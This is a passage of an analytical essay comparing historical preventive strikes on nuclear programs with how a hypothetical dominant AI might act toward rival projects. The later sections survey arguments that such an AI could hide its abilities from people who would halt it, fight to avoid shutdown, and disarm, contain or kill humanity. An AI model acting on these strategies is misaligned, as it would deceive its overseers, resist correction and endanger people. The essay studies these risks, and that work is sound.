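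Reiter replies that the reactor was never likely to produce a bomb. It used ordinary water and enriched fuel, which made it an inefficient source of plutonium, and estimates of how much it could produce differed enormously.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 8 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| CIA (1983) | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists (1979) | 2 kg | 4 years |
| French officials | 4 kg | 2 years |
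| Israeli officials | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid (2004) | 25 kg | About 4 months |

The CIA thought that Iraq could raise the reactor's plutonium output to about 10 kilograms by surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium. It also thought that inspectors or the French would probably notice. French technicians worked at the reactor and filed daily reports. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive fuel rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used fuel faster than a research reactor should, and France could have stopped supplying it.

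After the raid on Osirak, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their plants. Iraq stayed in the Nonproliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the new work went on elsewhere.

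Tamsett's best argument is that the raid forced Iraq to give up plutonium for uranium enrichment, which it never mastered. In August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994, and the former inspector David Albright estimated enough for two bombs by 1995. Reiter answers that Iraq had not solved the problems of weapon design either, so it probably would not have had a bomb in 1991 even without the raid.

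Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on newer Iraqi sources and takes a position between the two. She agrees with Tamsett that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route, but concludes that it also "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". A decade later, Iraq was close to having a bomb.

Reiter believes that a weapons effort already existed before the raid, because Saddam had ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb. His evidence for the order is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist. Reiter records in his notes that Saddam's son-in-law called Hamza a "professional liar". If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid did more harm than even Reiter thought, since it turned an ambition into an organized program.

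Pollack's argument also depends on Saddam's defeat in the Gulf War, which Israel could not have planned. The secret program was still running when he invaded Kuwait, and it ended only because he lost the war and had to admit inspectors. If he had stayed out of Kuwait, Iraq might have had a bomb by the mid-1990s, and the raid would look much less successful. Reiter's case is also open to question, because the inspectors he trusts to have caught cheating at Osirak did not discover the secret program in the 1980s, and Iraq might eventually have started one even if nobody had bombed the reactor.

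The consequences of Israel's raid on Osirak were also much milder than an attacker in Korea or South Asia could have expected. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Fuhrmann. Iraq was already at war with Iran, and Libya, which wanted to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona in revenge, could find no partner. France had supplied Osirak and refused to replace it. China, Pakistan and North Korea had to be able to build or repair more of their equipment themselves, so an attacker could not have counted on a supplier prolonging the delay by refusing to replace what was destroyed.

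### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States have hit far more of Iran's nuclear program than Israel hit of Iraq's. They began a second campaign on February 28, 2026, about eight months after the first, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026).

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps did not rule out an attack on Iran, but they thought it less likely than press coverage suggested because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Iran and Israel fired missiles directly at each other in 2024, so by June 2025 that reason no longer applied.

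They also predicted that bombing would probably fail, because Iran had spread out its plants, might be hiding others, and had the skilled people to rebuild "in relatively short order". The evidence so far does not support the prediction of a quick rebuild. By late October 2026 Rafael Grossi of the IAEA had seen no sign of repairs after either campaign, according to WGAU's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). The plants wrecked in 2025 have therefore been out of use for longer than the one year the illustration above allows for a partial success.

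But a ruined plant delays a bomb only if Iran has no other way to make one. The main uncertainty is the uranium Iran had already enriched to 60 percent. A confidential IAEA report in June 2026 said the agency had no information on the stockpile and was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). A month later, IAEA chief Grossi told Sputnik that the agency believed the uranium was still at the nuclear sites. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief pushes Iran for answers on bombed nuclear sites* quotes him calling communication with Tehran "broken".

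If Grossi is right about where the uranium is, Iran could not use it quickly. Retrieving it would probably take weeks or months and require special machinery and protective suits, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites*. Satellites would have a good chance of spotting work on that scale. But his belief is not based on a recent inspection, and Iran could have moved some of the material before the strikes.

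Iran may have made no repairs because it is unable to rebuild, or because it expects another attack on anything it repairs. It may also have decided to work elsewhere, as Iraq did after 1981 while inspectors looked at the wreckage of Osirak, though no public evidence shows that Iran is doing this. Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warned before these campaigns that bombing can drive a program underground and give the attacker "a false sense of security". Only inspectors on the ground could tell which explanation is right.

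### Whether restraint was a mistake

The best case for a strike is North Korea in June 1994. Most of its known plutonium lay in a single pond, next to the only plants that could separate it or make more. Kim Il Sung died the next month and famine followed, so North Korea would have had to rebuild when it was weakest. Instead, it recovered the fuel in 2003 and now has about 60 warheads, and its missiles can probably reach the United States. A supporter of the strike can argue that the United States now faces a worse risk than the one it avoided in 1994, because the danger to Seoul that stopped Perry remains and a war there could now be nuclear.

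Clinton could negotiate as well as strike or do nothing, and the resulting Agreed Framework stopped North Korea's plutonium production for eight years without a war. That was almost twice the delay that Robert Johnson had expected from a successful attack on China. A strike could not have destroyed the centrifuges that A. Q. Khan had yet to deliver. After a bombing, North Korea would also have had more reason to hide its next plant.

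Critics of American policy have a stronger complaint about 2002 and 2003, when the United States let the freeze collapse while the fuel was still in the pond and had nothing ready to replace it. Bombing the pond then would have carried much the same risk to Seoul as in 1994. Keeping the freeze in place while disputing the centrifuges would have been far less dangerous, though North Korea might not have agreed.

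Restraint is harder to defend in Pakistan's case, because no agreement froze work at Kahuta while India waited. In the autumn of 1981, Pakistan depended on one plant of fragile centrifuges and did not yet have the F-16s that would help it retaliate. By about 1986 it could build a bomb, and in 1987 Khan began selling centrifuge technology to Iran. Israel and the United States later fought two campaigns against the Iranian program that had started with his designs. An Indian raid that ruined Khan's plant and his reputation might have prevented some of this.

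India would have suffered most of the harm from such a raid, while much of the benefit would have gone to other countries. Gandhi could therefore have been right to refuse on India's behalf even if the world as a whole would have gained. That gain is uncertain, because Khan's most valuable goods were drawings and a list of suppliers, and bombing Kahuta would have destroyed neither. Pakistan might have built a larger and better hidden program, as Iraq did, and bought even more from the same suppliers. Fuhrmann thinks it possible, "and perhaps likely", that a raid would have led to war between India and Pakistan.

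The case is weakest for China, whose rapid buildup began only half a century later.

Defenders of restraint can also point out that the bomb has been less useful for bullying than Kennedy feared. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats governments made between 1918 and 2001 to force concessions. Fuhrmann reports that nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than others. This is good evidence against the fear of nuclear blackmail, but it has less bearing on Khan's sales or on the protection a bomb gives a government that provokes its neighbors by other means.

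The most obvious argument for restraint is that none of the three countries has used a nuclear weapon. They have had the bomb for a combined total of roughly 120 years, counting from 1964 for China, about 1986 for Pakistan and 2006 for North Korea. That record is reassuring, but it is too short to rule out a serious risk. If each country had run a 2 percent risk of nuclear war every year, the level at which the strike in the illustration breaks even, there would have been about a 9 percent chance of no nuclear war over that period.

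## Which of these constraints would bind a dominant AI

Some writers on AI safety expect that a sufficiently powerful AI system would have much the same motive to attack as the governments that debated these strikes, but far fewer reasons for restraint. This hypothetical system, a dominant AI, would pursue aims its makers did not intend and have more power than any human opponent. Saying that it "wants" or "fears" something describes how it would reliably behave and implies nothing about whether it has feelings.

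### The monopoly the United States did not use

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares AI with the early nuclear age in *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls a lead large enough to dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage", and asks whether whoever held one would use it to prevent any rival from emerging. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it could have threatened to bomb the industry of any country that started a nuclear program. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favored threatening or launching a first strike.

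The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946. Under the plan, a United Nations agency would have taken control of nuclear technology, and no permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed action against a violator. Stalin rejected it because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union, and by 1949 he had a bomb.

The American advantage was probably never decisive. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by Katja Grace (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its army, territory and industry in 1941–42. Losing a few cities to the small American stockpile might only have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

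Bostrom lists several constraints that can stop people from using such an advantage. People dislike risking everything they have, and they obey moral rules even when they would gain by breaking them. They cannot foresee the results of drastic steps. Conspirators who seize power must also worry that a smaller group among them will seize it next. Conquest also kills many people and costs a lot of money. Bostrom thinks an AI might face few of these constraints.

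*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that the prospect of a rival would by itself give a dominant AI a motive to look for a way to take away humanity's nuclear weapons and computers. People who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another, and the second might be a real threat to the first. Even if the two made a treaty instead of fighting, the first would have to share what it could otherwise have kept. In Gray's terms, disarming humanity for this reason would be a preventive strike, since the people concerned might have no plan to attack.

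Researchers disagree about how likely such a system is. A Lawfare reviewer called the book's thesis unproven, partly because the book had not settled how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, or whether an AI with the wrong ones would defeat humanity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

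### Sorting the reasons for restraint

Governments held back partly because their values and politics made them worry about allied cities, elections, the law and their reputations. An attacker with different values might not share those worries, but hidden plants and surviving engineers would hinder any attacker. Retaliation belongs partly to both kinds of constraint, because a threat to a city restrains only an attacker that cares about losing it.

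| Reason for restraint | Where it comes from | Likely effect on a dominant AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to allied or hostage populations | Attacker's values | None, unless it cares about people or needs them |
| Elections, law and reputation | Attacker's politics | Little, unless other powerful AIs object |
| Dislike of large gambles | Attacker's values | Unknown |
| Belief that a rival is tolerable | Attacker's values and forecasts | Possible |
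| Retaliation against the attacker's own assets | The world | Strong while people can reach its hardware |
| Dependence on the target | The world | Strong until machines can replace human labor |
| Hidden sites | The world | Strong, unless its surveillance is far better than a government's |
| Surviving knowledge and rebuilding | The world | Moderate, if it can strike again cheaply |
| Uncertainty about the result | The world | Weaker with better forecasting |

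### Hostages, politics and gambling

North Korea's artillery protected Yongbyon because Clinton and Perry cared what happened to Seoul. The most important difference between them and an AI indifferent to human life is that the same artillery would deter the AI only if it threatened something the AI needed.

Political damage, which was probably the deciding concern in the Chinese case, would also matter much less to an AI that no longer needed anyone's support. Such an AI would also have no internal critic like the State Department planner who wrote a 200-page objection, unless its makers had built in something that did the same job.

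An AI that was not yet dominant would have a reputation to protect, because people could still switch it off. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a game-theoretic model to show that if people would halt any highly capable AI, such an AI has reason to hide its abilities, whatever its aims, as long as it loses little enough by hiding them. Good behavior before an AI became dominant would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave afterward.

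Attitudes to risk are harder to predict. Bostrom observes that a state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of a tenfold expansion. Suppose that an attacker starts with one unit of resources. If it values every unit equally, the gamble is worth

0.1 × 10 = 1,

the same as staying put, and slightly better odds would make it attractive. If each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so that the attacker values resources by their square root, the gamble is worth only

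0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32.

Governments mostly act as if they value resources in the second way. An AI might not, but nobody has shown that it would value every extra unit equally. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects the aims of most minds to be messy rather than simple.

### States that sabotage rival AI projects

Human governments would bring their usual restraints to a conflict over AI. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a system of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes too close to superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that the threat alone might be enough, because states that expected sabotage would avoid provocative projects. If it wasn't, the states making the threat could take increasingly severe measures. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent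 AI* argues that the United States, China or Russia might each rationally make such a threat if a rival was about to succeed.

A series of escalating steps is useful only to governments that fear the last one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would attack the other's AI program, since both have nuclear weapons and many officials would see the program as harmless. They add that either country might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

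These proposals concern attackers that have cities and economies to lose, so they are little help in predicting how a dominant AI would treat people. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats a misaligned superintelligence as a danger to China as well as the United States, since it could take power from both.

### What an attacker would still have to find

A dominant AI that wanted to prevent a rival would first have to know where people were building it. Similarly, an attacker who did not care what happened to Seoul would still have had to find North Korea's enrichment plant at Kangson.

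Some of what an AI project would need is easy to see. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so chips might be a chokepoint for AI much as fissile material is for bombs. Progress in software is harder to see. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and argues that advances in AI are unlikely to leave a comparable trace. Bostrom thought that a government could identify most of the capable researchers, but that a secret project might look like ordinary software development.

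These warnings concern human intelligence agencies, and a dominant AI might be much better at surveillance. Better reasoning would also help it interpret what it saw. In 1964 Allen Whiting predicted the date of China's test more accurately than the CIA did, using the same photographs of the Lop Nur tower. But better reasoning can only partly make up for missing information. The analysts who misjudged Lanzhou, for example, could see the building but not the machinery inside it.

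Knowledge is harder to destroy than buildings. Robert Johnson raised the idea of killing China's nuclear specialists but objected that it was hardly possible and would be very hard to justify. He did not write that it would be wrong, though moral revulsion was presumably part of the difficulty.

An AI without scruples or allies would face only the practical objection. That objection would be stronger than in 1964, because the knowledge needed to build AI is in published papers and in the heads of many people in many countries. In an earlier essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would find it easier to get rid of humanity than to monitor people so thoroughly that they could never build a competitor.

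### An attacker with unlimited patience

In 1964, a delay of four or five years seemed too short to justify a strike. An actor that could easily strike again whenever a rival reappeared would have less reason to mind the short delay. The earlier calculation put the chance of starting at least one war in a dozen strikes at 72 percent, but that risk matters only to an attacker that a war can hurt.

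Governments also change their minds, as the American government did about China's bomb after Lyndon Johnson succeeded Kennedy. An AI that kept the same aims for decades would not face this constraint, although its makers or later versions of it might change those aims.

Patience does not solve the problem of hidden sites, however. Suppose that people need 4.5 years to build a rival and that the AI has a 50 percent chance of finding the project in any year. The chance of missing it throughout is

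0.5^4.5 ≈ 4.4 percent.

Over a dozen attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.044)^12 ≈ 42 percent.

If the AI has a 90 percent chance of finding the project each year, that figure falls to about 0.04 percent. The probabilities are invented, and the calculation treats each year's search as independent, which overstates the searcher's chances if a project is well hidden. But the example shows how much a patient attacker would depend on surveillance. The United States could live with having missed Lanzhou, but a dominant AI might lose its dominance if it missed a single project that produced an equal.

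A dominant AI might also strongly prefer results now to results later, a possibility Christiano mentions. Such an AI would find a monitored peace lasting centuries much less attractive.

### Power plants, chips and retaliation

An AI that still needed people would have a better reason for restraint. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that while people run the power plants, an AI would not kill them in a way that shut the plants down. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei imagines a very powerful AI that has no body of its own and acts through existing tools, robots and people. If such a system depended on chips from Taiwan, it would have a selfish reason to avoid a war there, whereas Robert Johnson feared such a war for the sake of an ally.

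The closest parallel is American policy toward Pakistan. The United States tolerated Pakistan's nuclear program for about as long as it needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan.

Mohseni works out how much protection this kind of dependence would give. In the model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources. People receive a share *x*, and if that is enough to keep them working, the AI is fully productive with the remaining 1 − *x*. Without people it keeps everything but produces only a fraction θ as much. An AI that cares nothing for people will therefore cooperate only if

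1 − *x* > θ, or *x* < 1 − θ.

Suppose people need 20 percent of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI would be 70 percent as productive without people as with them, it will give up at most 30 percent, so a bargain that meets this need is possible. Once it would be 90 percent as productive without them, it will give up at most 10 percent, and the bargain fails.

People can demand more if they can hurt the AI. If they can destroy a fraction γ of its full output, the limit rises to 1 − θ + γ. With θ at 0.9 and γ at 0.15, the AI would give up as much as 25 percent, which makes the bargain possible again. But a fixed threat matters less as the AI's output grows. Damage worth 10 units is 20 percent of an output of 50, but only 1 percent of an output of 1,000.

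Human weapons could also give a dominant AI a reason to attack. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with buried infrastructure might survive a nuclear war but would still have reason to disarm people, because radioactivity would make it harder to build precise electronics. Similarly, China's few missiles in 1969 made a Soviet attack more dangerous but also gave the Soviet Union another reason to attack.

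No one knows how long an AI would depend on people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to prefer machines, because people are slow, make mistakes and could switch it off. Mohseni assumes that dependence declines as AI becomes more capable, but allows that new work for people might keep appearing.

Mohseni's model also tests whether people stay as well off as before, which is stricter than testing whether the AI attacks, because an AI might refuse people a generous share and still leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that an AI might take nothing from people if it could get what it wanted without doing so. The model leaves out the fear of a new rival, which could lead even that AI to interfere.

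### Other AIs, and bargains with people

Several powerful AIs might restrain one another. If one attacked people to prevent competition, the others could reasonably wonder whether they were next. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, replies that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer steals from other people. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's workings, so they wouldn't need to judge each other's trustworthiness by how each treats humans. The supplement says it is hard to predict whether there would be several comparable AIs at all.

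Mohseni shows what policing among AIs would require if systems that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose AIs that care about people leave them 10 percent of resources, and monitors catch half of the AIs that leave people nothing. The monitors must then take more than 20 percent of the resources of each AI they catch, or the uncaring systems will outgrow the rest. If the monitors are AIs too, their policing weakens as uncaring systems spread among them.

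Competition between AIs could also make things worse. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is a war between AIs in which each side has to grab resources quickly. In such a war, even a brief delay could decide who won.

The other option is bargaining. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property, so that the AIs gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. Their proposal excludes the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from people. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the economic case for trade with a weaker partner assumes the partner will continue to exist, and does not show that the stronger party gains more from trade than from conquest.

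Instead of goods, people could offer a dominant AI a promise not to build a rival and let it inspect their computers. North Korea accepted a freeze of this kind in 1994. An AI might value such an agreement if it could detect cheating better than the inspectors at Yongbyon could.

People would have more trouble trusting the AI, because little might prevent it from demanding better terms once it had grown stronger. Mohseni therefore thinks people should seek binding commitments while they can still halt the AI's development.

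### Whether a rival would be tolerable

Robert Johnson thought the United States could live with a Chinese bomb, and he expected that to last a long time. China would have had to become a major industrial power to become a first-rank nuclear power, and he thought being one would give it even more reason to avoid war.

A dominant AI might make the same judgment about a newcomer. IAPS argues that a small initial lead in AI could grow rapidly once AI systems take over AI research. If so, a newcomer that started years later might never catch up, and would be easy to ignore or contain. But if progress levels off, the newcomer could catch up, and a preventive strike would look more attractive. George Rathjens's 1964 objection that a weak opponent can sometimes do enormous damage with a small investment also applies.

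In his reply to Soares, Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could contain humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources, reducing the chance of serious trouble from people to much less than one in a billion. Another commenter suggested that an AI society could easily assign several AI guards to every human being. People would have lost control of their future, but an AI with such guards would not need to kill anyone to prevent a rival from emerging.

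Christiano argues that containing people would take so few of an AI's resources that even a faint concern for them could be enough for it to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they hardly care about. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that small fractions still matter. Earth is about 0.2 percent of the solar system's mass outside the Sun, and they doubt that someone with $50 billion would give away the same proportion, $100 million, to satisfy a stranger's whim. Christiano seems to be counting everything the AI might eventually reach, which makes Earth's share vastly smaller.

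The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the AI would care about people even slightly. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* calls this unlikely. Christiano doesn't see how anyone could be so confident, and puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50 percent than 99.

Christiano's argument is weakest for an AI with only a narrow lead. Such an AI might be unable to guard everyone, and Christiano accepts that killing people could be the easiest way for it to make itself safe. It would also have the most to fear from a second AI. But it would still depend on human industry, and people could damage its hardware. In Grace's 2014 discussion, he argued that without a sudden jump in ability, governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant AI firm's assets than to let the firm take over.

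The human fear of being overtaken could make a strike more likely. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down, while the AI either cooperates or fights. If people trust the AI and it would do worse by fighting than by cooperating, it cooperates. If it would do at least as well by fighting, the only equilibrium is conflict. Expecting an imminent shutdown makes fighting more attractive to the AI, so both sides might have reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate, as Rendall and colleagues also warn. An AI that struck first for this reason would meet Gray's definition of pre-emption.
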